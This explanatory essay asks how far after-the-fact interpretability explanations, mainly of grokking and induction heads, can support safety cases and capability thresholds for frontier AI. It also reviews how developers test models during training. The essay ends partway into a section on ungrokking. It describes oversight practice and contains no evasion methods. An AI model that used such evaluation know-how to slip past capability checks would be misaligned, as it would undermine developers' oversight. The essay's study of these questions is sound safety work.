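# What explanation without prediction contributes to AI safety arguments

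## Explanations, forecasts and safety arguments

Neural networks acquire their abilities during training, some of them suddenly. Researchers can often explain a sudden change after it has happened, sometimes by identifying the parts of the network responsible, even though nobody forecast it. One well-studied case comes from language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 of them through training. In models with more than one layer, the ability to use earlier text to predict what comes next (in-context learning) improved abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. Components called induction heads formed in the same window, and removing them from the simplest models eliminated almost all of the ability. Researchers who have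 done this work can identify the components that produced the ability, but the team that first observed the change could not have predicted it a month earlier.

The gap matters for safety because the next ability to appear may be dangerous. Olsson and colleagues argued that if capabilities can form abruptly, harmful behaviour can too, and gave this as a reason to study the change closely. Developers of the most capable models, called frontier models, have begun to write structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release or to continue training. An explanation of how the system works is an obvious thing to include, but what it contributes depends on what kind of statement it is and which model the argument concerns.

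### Looking inside a network

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to bring the network's outputs closer to the desired ones. For a language model, that mostly means predicting the next token of a text. Developers periodically save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a complete working model that researchers can run, test, and examine internally. They can also resume training from it, even several times with one thing changed each time.

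Most language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token of the text, and successive layers of components add to those numbers. One such component, the attention head, carries information from one place in the text to another. For each position, it calculates how much to draw from each earlier position, mixes the information found there in those proportions, and adds the result to the list at the current position. Because the components contribute by addition, a researcher can run the model without one head and see what is missing.

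Attention heads usually work as part of a circuit, a set of connected model components that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the model's computation as a graph whose nodes are components, or patterns of activity that stand for a concept, and whose edges are the flow of information. A circuit is then a subgraph whose parts jointly contribute to a particular behaviour. Induction heads, for example, belong to a circuit of two heads in different layers, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it.

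Mechanistic interpretability is the study of these internal computations and how they produce a network's behaviour. Ordinary testing, by contrast, feeds the model inputs and records the outputs without examining its internals. Mechanistic interpretability is slow and expensive, and Barez and colleagues present it as a complement to testing, useful when someone needs to know how a model does something as well as that it does it.

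### Explaining, forecasting, intervening

A retrospective explanation is an account of how a trained network does something, or came to do it, worked out after the behaviour appeared. For example, someone might explain that a model repeats names correctly because two particular heads find the last place the name began and copy the rest. Such an explanation may be entirely right and may rest on careful experiments, since "retrospective" refers only to when it was worked out.

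A forecast is a statement, recorded before the event, of whether or when a model will acquire a behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a clear example from research on memorisation. In 2023, Stella Biderman and co-workers tried to predict, before a model was fully trained, whether it would reproduce a specific passage of its training text, using smaller models and early checkpoints of the same run. Such a prediction is a forecast because it names a model and a behaviour and can turn out false.

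An intervention prediction is a claim about what will change if somebody alters a named part of the model or its training. It need not cover when anything will happen without the change. For example, Olsson and colleagues reasoned that if induction heads were the source of in-context learning, a one-layer model, which ordinarily acquires little of this ability, should acquire it after a small design change that let a single layer do what normally takes two. When they made the change, the one-layer models acquired the ability, and deeper models acquired it earlier than before.

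That result is good evidence that the explanation identified a cause, at least in small models (the researchers rated its bearing on large ones as weak). But no one could have used it to forecast when an unaltered model goes through the transition, let alone which ability would come next. Writers use "predict" for both kinds of claim. Olsson and colleagues write about what their hypothesis predicts for an altered architecture, while Barez and colleagues write about predicting whether and when a model will acquire a hazardous capability. When a safety argument cites "predictive success", readers have to check which kind it refers to.

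Forecasts can work without explanations. Researchers can predict a large model's average error before training it by fitting curves, called scaling laws, to the results of smaller training runs, without explaining any of the model's circuits. Barez and colleagues point out that scaling laws predict single abilities much less well, because one ability can improve suddenly while the average error over thousands of them falls smoothly.

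Anyone who has read about induction heads can now forecast, with some confidence, that a new transformer of ordinary design will acquire in-context learning early in training. That confidence comes mostly from having seen the same thing happen in dozens of models, and it applies to an ability that is already familiar. The difficult case for safety is the first occurrence of something, because no such record exists.

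### Safety cases and capability thresholds

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice comes from industries where failures can kill people, such as aviation and nuclear power. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) keep the traditional wording, which requires the argument to show that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) goes further, holding that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. It counts training as development, so under this broader definition a safety case can cover a model that is still changing.

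Explanations already have a recognised place in safety arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes mechanistic evidence among the families of evidence that a safety case may use, and causal or explanatory arguments among its types of argument. It also warns that the capabilities of AI systems emerge unpredictably, and gives this as one reason why methods from aviation cannot be applied to AI unchanged.

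A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said stronger safeguards must be in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. A model that reaches High must have sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches Critical must have them while it is still in development. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. Other companies have set different thresholds. In March 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, set one at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher.

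Timing matters when a safety argument relies on thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. (Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026.) Such a promise is hard to keep without some idea of when the next level will arrive, and a description of how the present model works does not provide that.

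### Which model is the claim about?

Before weighing an explanation offered in support of a safety claim, it helps to write down as exactly as possible which model the claim is about, such as a particular set of weights saved on a particular date. "Our models" can cover the model the researchers have now, the one that will exist when training ends, and the one the company plans to build next year. Claims about these models require very different evidence, even when they all concern the same dangerous ability, such as breaking into a company's computer network without human help.

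Some safety claims concern a single checkpoint, such as "The model saved on 1 June cannot break into a company's network unaided." The explanation and the claim concern the same weights, so nobody has to predict what training will do. Here an explanation may offer something that testing cannot. Barez and colleagues list verifying the absence of a capability among the tasks for which mechanistic methods are most needed, because a behavioural test can only confirm that a capability is present. However, an analysis can find one route by which the model produces a behaviour, confirm it by experiment, and still miss a second route. The claim also applies only until the model is fine-tuned, or trained further on a narrower body of data, because fine-tuning produces new weights that need their own argument.

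**Later checkpoints of the same run.** The claim here is that no checkpoint between now and the end of this run will be able to break into a company's network unaided. The researchers' evidence, however, comes from weights that training is about to overwrite. Barez and colleagues caution that an explanation validated at one checkpoint may not apply to other checkpoints of the same model. They note that the components that carry out an algorithm can change while the algorithm persists, and that induction heads can turn into heads of another type. They also cite some small artificial set-ups in which in-context learning appears and later fades, even as the model's overall error continues to fall. Tracking a known circuit would address part of this problem, but the claim also includes a forecast that the run will not build any new mechanism sufficient for the ability.

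Developers have begun to need claims of this kind. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. To justify continuing a run, a developer has to make claims about checkpoints that do not yet exist. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration for now, citing the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability.

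A forecast is easier to make if it covers only the stretch of training up to the next round of tests. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that company policies typically provide for tests during training as well as before and after deployment. How far apart the tests can safely be depends on how fast abilities can form, and the forum post *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* used the induction-head finding to address this. It noted that in-context learning had emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computing power, inferred that some other change in risk might need threefold or less, and concluded that the company that planned to test more often had the wiser policy. Olsson and colleagues reported an even narrower window, a doubling in the number of tokens. The post's inference seems reasonable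 as a warning, but it relies on the speed of the transition and not on the circuit behind it, so a record of the ability over training would have supported it equally well.

**A model not yet trained.** Suppose a developer claims, "The model we train next year, with ten times the computing power, will not be able to break into a company's network unaided." That model has no weights to examine yet, so the claim needs a longer-range forecast and the further assumption that what researchers found in one model holds for another of a different size and perhaps with different training data. OpenAI faced a decision of this sort in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training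 run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it carried out smaller-scale training and evaluations to gather evidence about behaviour, safeguards and alignment. Someone still had to judge how far the results of the smaller runs would apply to the large one. An explanation of the smaller models might strengthen that judgement, if there were grounds to expect the same mechanism at the larger scale. Olsson and colleagues had causal evidence for their small models but mostly correlational evidence for their large ones.

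### The question and the main positions

People disagree about what a safety argument can take from an explanation that came after the event and forecast nothing. Some see such explanations as an early step towards forecasting. Olsson and colleagues hoped that understanding internal structures would help in anticipating the safety problems of more powerful models, and in some cases an internal change came before the behaviour it supports, so somebody watching for it could in principle have had notice. Barez and colleagues are more sceptical. They observe that in nearly all of these cases researchers analysed the finished mechanism first and then traced it backwards through saved checkpoints, and they conclude that such warning signals need testing on events that have not yet happened before anyone relies on them. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a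 conference of more than 100 participants, likewise treats forecasting the effects of AI systems as very challenging, in part because it inherently concerns the future. Others would say that much of the work does not need explanations to provide forecasts. On this view, an explanation of a finished model is useful if it helps an auditor decide where to look or an engineer decide what to change, and any forecast that the safety case needs comes from repeated testing and from trends across many models. People who hold these views may agree about every experiment and still disagree about a particular safety case, usually because they have different models in mind.

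## Reading a retrospective explanation: grokking and induction heads

People who say that interpretability research has explained a sudden change in a neural network usually mean either grokking or the formation of induction heads in language models. In grokking, a small network memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, learns to answer questions it has not seen. Researchers explained both changes after they had happened. Their evidence comes from finished networks, checkpoints saved during training, and experiments that altered the training, and these sources support rather different conclusions.

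### Grokking before it had an explanation

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported the effect in small transformers trained to fill in tables of mathematical operations, much like a school multiplication table with some entries missing. The researchers trained each network on part of a table and tested it on the rest. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 5 comes after 4. Many of the operations used modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. Modulo 7, for example, the numbers run from 0 to 6, and 3 + 5 gives 1.

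In their most dramatic run, the network trained on half the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all the training entries right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it improved very little until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to get nearly everything right.

Power and colleagues learned a lot about this delay without analysing any circuit. Smaller training sets made it longer. For one operation, when the network had between 25 and 30% of the table, removing a further 1% of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. Weight decay, a standard technique that steadily shrinks the weights during training, helped more than anything else they tried. They could therefore already predict which changes would speed up or delay the transition. They also plotted the output layer of a network trained on modular addition and found the numbers arranged in a circle.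 This was a clue to the mechanism, but they did not work out how the network used it.

### How the network adds

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains grokking in a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

The network turns addition into rotation. It places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/p, where p is the modulus and k, the frequency, is how many times the numbers go round the circle as a runs from 0 to p − 1. Turning by the angle for a and then by the angle for b gives the angle for a + b. Adding p to a sum adds k full turns, so sums that are equal modulo p land at the same point on the circle.

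The network does this with sines and cosines. Its first layer of weights converts a and b into the cosine and sine of their angles. The middle of the network multiplies these together, using the school identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, to get the cosine and sine for a + b. The output weights then turn back by the angle of each candidate answer c. The score for c is approximately

score(c) = sum over a few frequencies k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

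although in the trained network some frequencies count for more than others. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens exactly when c is the right answer.

A small case shows why the network needs several frequencies. If p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, the right answer is 1.

| Candidate answer c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
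| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than its neighbours. Adding k = 2 widens the gap to 1.60, because both waves peak at the right answer and partly cancel at its neighbours. A single frequency separates answers much less well modulo 113. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right one, but at k = 35 it scores −0.990. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

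They checked this account by changing the finished network's calculations. The network did clearly worse when they removed any one of the five frequencies from its output, and better when they removed everything except those frequencies, which cut the loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) by 70%. An explanation that merely resembled the network's behaviour would probably have left out something useful, but this one left out mostly noise, so it is about as complete as an explanation of a trained network gets. It still explains only the finished network, and the next step was to find out how training had produced it.

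### Three phases, found afterwards

After Nanda and colleagues identified the five frequencies, they went back through the training run and calculated two progress measures, which track a mechanism as it forms. For restricted loss, they kept only the five frequencies and a constant term in the network's output and measured the loss. A low restricted loss means that the addition circuit works by itself. For excluded loss, they removed only the five frequencies and measured the loss on the training examples. A low excluded loss means that the network can answer those examples without the circuit, presumably from memory.

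The researchers used the two measures to divide the run into three phases. They counted in epochs, and each epoch was one step because each step used the whole training set.

- **Memorisation, steps 0 to 1,400.** Training loss and excluded loss fell together, while restricted loss and test loss stayed high. The network was learning the training answers without using the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation, steps 1,400 to 9,400.** Test loss stayed flat, and anyone watching only that would have concluded that nothing was happening. But restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose, so the network was coming to rely on the circuit even for answers it had already memorised.
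- **Cleanup, steps 9,400 to 14,000.** Weight decay removed the memorised solution, which needed larger weights than the circuit did, and test loss suddenly dropped.

The sudden improvement therefore came after the circuit had formed. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on this work, attributes the delay to the memorised solution, which acted as noise that badly hampered the general one. Performance jumped when the general solution became strong enough to compete.

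Nobody could have used the long fall in restricted loss as a warning during training, because calculating it requires frequencies that Nanda and colleagues read off the network at the end of training. They trained four more networks of the same design from different random starting weights, and each settled on its own set of three or four frequencies. All five networks finished memorising at around step 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup happened at different times. So even a complete understanding of one run was not enough to predict when the next would grok, and the researchers acknowledged that they had no general way to predict the timing.

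They mention a version of excluded loss that avoids part of the problem. It removes each of the 56 possible frequencies in turn and takes the largest resulting loss, so nobody needs to know in advance which frequencies the network will use. One could calculate it during training, but only after learning from earlier networks that this kind of network uses waves to add. Even closely related tasks can need different measures. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that one measure, based on how few frequencies dominate, tracks grokking well for modular addition, but that multiplication needs another, based on whether the waves are mainly sines or mainly cosines.

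### Turning grokking on and off

Calculations on old checkpoints can show that the circuit formed before test loss fell. To find out what caused the delay, researchers had to change the training. When Nanda and colleagues retrained their network without weight decay, it did not grok. Excluded loss did not rise either, which suggests that the circuit never formed. Replacing weight decay with dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, still produced grokking, but replacing it with a different penalty on large weights did not. The network generalised straight away when trained on 60% or more of the table, and had still not generalised after 40,000 steps when trained on 20% or less.

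The experiment by Nanda and colleagues gives good evidence that weight decay drove the transition in their own set-up, over the length of training they used. It doesn't show that grokking always needs weight decay. The million-step run that Power and colleagues reported used none, and the network eventually generalised. Nanda and colleagues speculate that instabilities in training can have a similar effect without an explicit penalty.

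*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) had already explained the delay without relying on a particular circuit. It compared how training loss and test loss vary with the overall size of the weights, and argued that a mismatch between the two causes grokking. The researchers used this explanation to produce grokking in image, language and molecule tasks, where it does not normally occur, and to eliminate it in the mathematical tasks where it does. These results strongly support their explanation of the delay. They also show that someone can learn to control a transition without knowing what algorithm the network will end up with.

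Three years after the algorithm was known, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explained how training finds the waves in a two-layer network without attention by describing a "lottery ticket" mechanism. In this field, a lottery ticket is a part of the network that can do the task by itself and succeeds largely because of its random starting weights. Networks don't all learn the same algorithm, either. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier work in which different training settings led networks to qualitatively different mechanisms for the same addition task.

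### How an induction head works

With induction heads, researchers understood the circuit before they knew about the transition. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* builds on the same group's work from the year before, which found these heads in two-layer models and worked out from the weights how they operate. By then, large language models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt was also well known.

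Suppose a model has to predict the next token in the sequence A B C A B, where the letters stand for any tokens. The first of the circuit's two heads copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position that holds C also records that B came just before. The second head, in a later layer, is the induction head itself. At the final B, it finds the earlier position marked as coming after a B and copies C from there, which raises the model's score for C as the next token.

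The pattern an induction head completes doesn't depend on which tokens are in it, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by a test on random tokens. They gave the model a random sequence and then repeated it. A head counted as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time and raised that token's score. Because the tokens were random, a head could not pass by having learned common phrases.

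### What the saved copies of the language models showed

To measure in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues took the loss at the 500th token of a text and subtracted the loss at the 50th. Later tokens are easier to predict, so the result is negative, and a larger gap means that the model gets more help from the earlier text. Before the transition the gap was less than 0.15 nats, the unit of loss. Afterwards it was about 0.4, so a typical correct token received roughly one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Most of the growth came between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, although Olsson and colleagues place the change in their small models a little earlier, at 1 to 3 billion.

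After the transition, the score stayed at around 0.4 for the rest of training, and it was nearly the same for a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. The larger model predicts better throughout the text, at the 50th token as well as the 500th, so the score, which is the difference in loss between those two positions, hardly changes. A flat score is therefore weak evidence that the mechanism also stayed the same.

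The models' mistakes changed in a way that fits the explanation. The researchers compared predictions from before and after the window on the opening of a Harry Potter novel. The later model was better at finishing "Dursleys", a name it had already seen in the passage. But it was worse at "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs". We would expect that mistake from a circuit that copies what followed the same word earlier, but not from a general improvement in language ability.

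How closely the two changes can be shown to coincide depends on how often the developers saved the model. For the small models, Olsson and colleagues had 200 checkpoints, one for roughly every 50 million tokens. For the large ones they had about 15, with the gap doubling each time, so most of the large models have only one checkpoint inside the window, at about 4.3 billion tokens. As the researchers pointed out, seeing induction heads and in-context learning appear between the same two checkpoints is much less informative when the checkpoints are billions of tokens apart.

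"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also raises the more basic possibility that the model learns at this point how to combine heads from different layers, which would make both induction heads and other useful circuits possible. Induction heads would then appear at the same time as in-context learning but be responsible for only part of it. More frequent checkpoints would not settle this.

### The smeared-key experiment

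An experiment on the architecture gets closer to an answer. An attention head determines where to draw information from by comparing a query, calculated at the current position, with a key at each earlier position. In an ordinary one-layer model, the key for C contains information about C but not about the B before it, so the head can't find "the token that came after B". This is why the circuit normally needs two layers.

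Olsson and colleagues changed the keys so that each was a blend of the keys from two neighbouring positions:

new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1).

The proportion s lies between 0 and 1, and training sets it separately for each head. This "smeared" key lets a single head match on the previous token directly. This is the design change mentioned earlier, which gave one-layer models in-context learning and made it appear earlier in two-layer models. If induction heads had been only one of several important sources of in-context learning, part of the improvement in the two-layer models might have come early and the rest at the usual time.

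The result is better evidence than the coincidence in timing, because the researchers changed one specific thing and in-context learning changed with it. It shows that making induction easy is enough to cause the jump in one- and two-layer models, the only sizes for which they report the comparison. Large models could also have other mechanisms.

The rest of the causal evidence came from removing heads from trained models, but "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no such results for its full-scale models, partly because the computation needed to test every head grows faster than the size of the model. A comment published alongside the paper indicates that the simple account is incomplete even in a small model. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replaced the attention of each head with an idealised version and measured how much of the head's contribution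 survived. The figure was 99% for the first head and about 65% for the induction head. Allowing the idealised induction head to match on two preceding tokens instead of one raised its figure to about 75%.

### How gradual learning can look sudden

The smeared-key experiment does not explain why the transition is so abrupt. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studied this abruptness in a two-layer transformer. Each example gave the model two labeled pictures of handwritten characters, then a picture of one of those characters to label. The labels changed at random from one example to the next, so the model could get the answer only from the context. For a long time it picked one of the two labels in the context and was right half the time. Then its accuracy rose suddenly to 99.99%.

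In a technique they call clamping, the researchers fixed one part of the circuit in its finished form from the start of training and watched how the model learned the rest. Earlier studies had mostly intervened on finished models or saved checkpoints, which made it hard to say what had caused the shape of the learning curve.

When they did the first head's work for the model, the change was still abrupt and took less than half as many steps. When they left the model only the copying of the label to learn, it learned smoothly. When they left only the matching of the current picture to the earlier one, learning was also fairly smooth. They concluded that the sudden change probably comes from the interaction of three parts, each of which the model can learn gradually: passing information forward from the previous token, matching, and copying.

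This can happen when success depends on the product of several quantities. If three quantities each rise steadily from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9, their product rises from 0.001 to 0.125 to 0.729, slowly at first and then sharply. Training strengthens the effect, because improving one quantity brings almost no reward while the other two are still low.

The same experiments showed a problem with removing heads one at a time. The model had eight heads in its second layer, and many of them had become induction heads. The strongest head alone was right about 98% of the time, and the other seven together did equally well without it. Removing the strongest therefore lowered accuracy by only about 1%, and removing any other made almost no difference. From removal alone, a researcher could have wrongly concluded that none of the heads mattered. Singh and colleagues warn against relying only on removal, since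 one head can compensate for the loss of another.

They could also explain why some data delayed the transition. Matching took longer to learn when there were more kinds of character, and copying took longer when there were more labels. They suggest that training one part in isolation, which is much quicker than waiting for the whole circuit to form, might indicate how new data will affect the full run. That would be a step towards forecasting the timing, but clamping requires already knowing what the finished circuit looks like, and they tried it only on a small artificial task.

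### What to ask of any such explanation

The evidence in the two cases looks like this when sorted by how researchers obtained it.

| | Grokking in modular addition | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Known before the transition was analysed | Late generalisation; the effects of data and weight decay; numbers arranged in a circle | In-context learning in large models; the two-head circuit in small ones |
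| Calculated afterwards from checkpoints | Restricted and excluded loss; the three phases | The in-context learning score; the window in which the heads formed |
| Tested by changing a finished network | Removing frequencies | Removing heads, in small models |
| Tested by changing the training or design | Weight decay, dropout, amount of data | Smeared keys; clamping |

Neither column contains a forecast, because nobody recorded one. Barez and colleagues report growing calls for interpretability research to make falsifiable and reproducible claims. A reader who finds this kind of explanation in a safety argument can apply that standard by asking some practical questions.

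1. Which checkpoint did the researchers need in order to define their measure? If they needed the final one, as for restricted loss, nobody could have calculated the measure during that run.
2. Did the internal measure change before the behaviour, or at the same time? Restricted loss began to fall thousands of steps before test loss did. The scores for induction heads rose in the same window as in-context learning, so watching them would have given little notice.
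3. How far apart were the checkpoints? If the gap is wide, two changes can look simultaneous when one came well before the other.
4. Did anyone change the training, or only the finished network? Removing a part afterwards can show that the network uses it now. It takes a change to the training or the architecture to show what brought the transition about.
5. Could another part of the network do the same job? If removing a component has little effect, it is worth checking what that component can do alone.
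6. How many runs did the researchers analyse, and how different were they? Nanda and colleagues repeated their main experiment from five random starting points. Olsson and colleagues trained each model once, and models that shared a dataset saw the same text in the same order, which could make their timing look more regular than it is.
7. What result would have counted against the explanation? If the one-layer model with smeared keys had failed to improve, the case for induction heads would have been much weaker. When a paper reports no experiment that could have gone badly for its explanation, the explanation may still be right, but nobody has yet put it at risk.

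## How much an explanation that predicted nothing counts as evidence

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether an explanation has to be able to predict. They also disagree about whether a correct prediction supports a theory more than an equally good fit to results its author already knew. Both disputes affect how much weight readers should give an explanation of grokking or induction heads that researchers worked out after observing them.

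### Must an explanation be able to predict?

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) held that an explanation is fully adequate only if it could have served as a prediction. Philosophers call this the symmetry thesis. Hempel and Oppenheim treated an explanation as a deduction that starts from general laws and the conditions that held at the start, and concludes with a description of the event. The premises must be true and testable, and the deduction must need the laws. One of their examples is a thermometer plunged into hot water, whose mercury drops briefly before it rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than the glass did. Anyone who knew the laws and starting conditions in time could have predicted the drop.

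Many everyday explanations would not have let anyone predict the event they explain. Hempel and Oppenheim mention a car that overturned "because" a tyre burst at high speed. Nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone, so they considered the explanation incomplete. "The network grokked because weight decay removed the memorised solution" is incomplete in the same way. It is true of the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, but nobody could use it to calculate the step at which test loss would fall.

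Michael Scriven objected in 1959 that some good explanations could never have been predictions. He argued that evolutionary biologists explain without predicting, and he gave a medical example. Paresis, a brain disease, has only one cause, untreated syphilis, so a doctor can explain a case of paresis by the earlier infection. But few patients with untreated syphilis develop paresis, so the same doctor, seeing the patient years earlier, would have predicted that this one would escape it. By Hempel and Oppenheim's standard, this explanation is incomplete, like that of the burst tyre, and only shows where to look for the missing conditions, but on either view of what counts as an explanation, the doctor could not have predicted this patient's paresis.

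Other critics pointed out that people often predict successfully without an explanation, and that quantum mechanics explains single events that it cannot predict. By the late 1960s most philosophers had given up the symmetry thesis.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that researchers know every weight in a neural network and can repeat an experiment exactly. In principle, anyone with the starting weights, the data and the training procedure can derive everything that will happen by running the training. But this takes as long as the training being predicted, and watching grokking happen a second time doesn't help anyone understand it.

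James Woodward's account of explanation, which he set out most fully in 2003, fits interpretability research better. Woodward holds that explaining something means showing how it would have been different if someone had intervened. Syphilis explains paresis because treating the infection would have prevented the disease. A falling barometer lets people predict rain but does not explain it, because holding the needle still would not prevent the rain. The work on grokking and induction heads counts as explanation by this standard, since researchers altered the networks or their training and reported what changed.

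In *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009), Douglas agrees that the symmetry thesis was too strict, because an explanation need not have been able to predict the event it explains. But she argues that an explanation should lead to other predictions that someone can test. Contrary to Scriven, evolutionary theory meets this condition, because it implies, for example, that nobody will find human fossils alongside those of *Tyrannosaurus rex*. Kipling's story of how the leopard got its spots fails it because the story implies nothing about which other animals should have spots. Douglas also repeats the philosopher J. D. Trout's warning that the feeling of understanding is a poor guide. Once people know how something turned out, they can settle on an account they would never have constructed beforehand and become too confident in it.

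Douglas defines a prediction by what the predictor knows, not by when the event happens. A claim about an old checkpoint that nobody has examined would therefore count as a prediction, although it is not a forecast in the sense used here. This means researchers can test an explanation on archived training runs without waiting for the next model.

### Fitting a result and predicting it

Accommodating a result means building a theory to fit something already known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the argument over the value of accommodation to the nineteenth century. William Whewell thought a theory could not correctly predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar".

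Suppose a team switches off one attention head and the model's accuracy falls. A fall had a probability of 0.9 under the team's account, M, and 0.3 under a rival account. If the team had fixed M before the experiment, the result favours M by three to one. A reader who had thought the two accounts equally likely should now give M a probability of 75%.

Now suppose the team looked at the result before writing their account, and would have written a different one if accuracy had held steady. Their account was then almost certain to fit the result whether or not they understood the model. The fit is therefore little evidence that they understood it, and the reader should stay close to 50%.

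Colin Howson and others object that what follows from a hypothesis cannot depend on when somebody thought of it. They are right that the ratio between M and that one rival is still three to one, but M had more rivals than the reader can see. Suppose the team could have written any of ten accounts, all equally plausible beforehand, and the observed result had a probability of 0.9 under five of them, including M, and 0.1 under the other five. The result raises the probability of M from 10% to 18%, but it raises the probability of four unpublished accounts by the same amount.

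*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) traces prediction's advantage over accommodation to overfitting, which means matching the accidental noise in a set of data as well as the real pattern. It suggests that accommodation is a poor method only when nothing guards against overfitting. In the paper's thought experiment, Penny Predictor builds a theory from part of the data and predicts the rest accurately, while Annie Accommodator builds hers from all of it. Penny's success is a sign that she did not overfit, but a reader who can inspect and score both theories doesn't need that sign.

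The score they have in mind comes from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike:

score = log(probability of the data under the model's best-fitting version) − number of adjustable parameters.

A model with two adjustable parameters and a log-probability of −20 scores −22. A model with eight parameters and a log-probability of −16 fits the data better but scores −24, so we should expect it to predict new data less well.

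Researchers who search for circuits run a similar risk. Each attention head they keep gives them another chance to match the model's outputs on their examples, and a "circuit" that contains most of the model will match them almost automatically. Researchers can guard against this by keeping the circuit small and testing it on new inputs.

Searching for a head whose activity tracks a behaviour is also risky because, with many heads to search, one can match by chance. The philosopher Deborah Mayo discusses a study that made so many comparisons between infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, and later traits, such as nail-biting, that some strong correlations were likely to turn up by chance. If a model has 100 heads, and each has an independent 5% chance of changing during the same stretch of training in which a new ability appears, the chance that at least one will do so is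 over 99%.

Evidence can strongly support a claim even when the claim was built to fit it. Mayo's example is a class average calculated from the students' test scores. The claim "the average is x" is built to fit the scores, but it would not fit them if it were false. John Worrall considers harder cases, in which researchers use the data to set a number that the theory leaves open. The wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of sodium light, so physicists calculate it from the pattern of light and dark bands in an experiment. That pattern supports the completed theory only if there is independent support for the idea that light is a wave.

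Nanda and colleagues found five frequencies in the network they analysed. The rotation account would have fitted a different five equally well, so the particular values are no evidence that the network adds by rotating. The researchers got better evidence when they removed everything except those frequencies from the output, because the network's performance improved when it could easily have got worse.

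Some people doubt that prediction has any special value. John Maynard Keynes thought it only seemed to, because people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, even identifies one advantage of accommodation, which is that nobody is likely to have manipulated the data to suit a theory that did not yet exist. Many sceptics can still accept that successful prediction is a sign of some other merit, such as a reliable method or a theory that nobody has adjusted to fit the data. Scientists do behave as if prediction matters. *State of the field*, a survey of this debate, observes that when a scientist falsely claims to have predicted her results, the deception seems to undercut the results themselves. Someone reviewing a safety argument therefore has good reason to ask for a dated record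 of what the researchers expected.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

At least one retrospective explanation in interpretability research later led to risky predictions. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, began with the familiar picture of a network with one circuit for memorising and another for the general solution. They asked why training should ever prefer the second when the first already gets every training example right.

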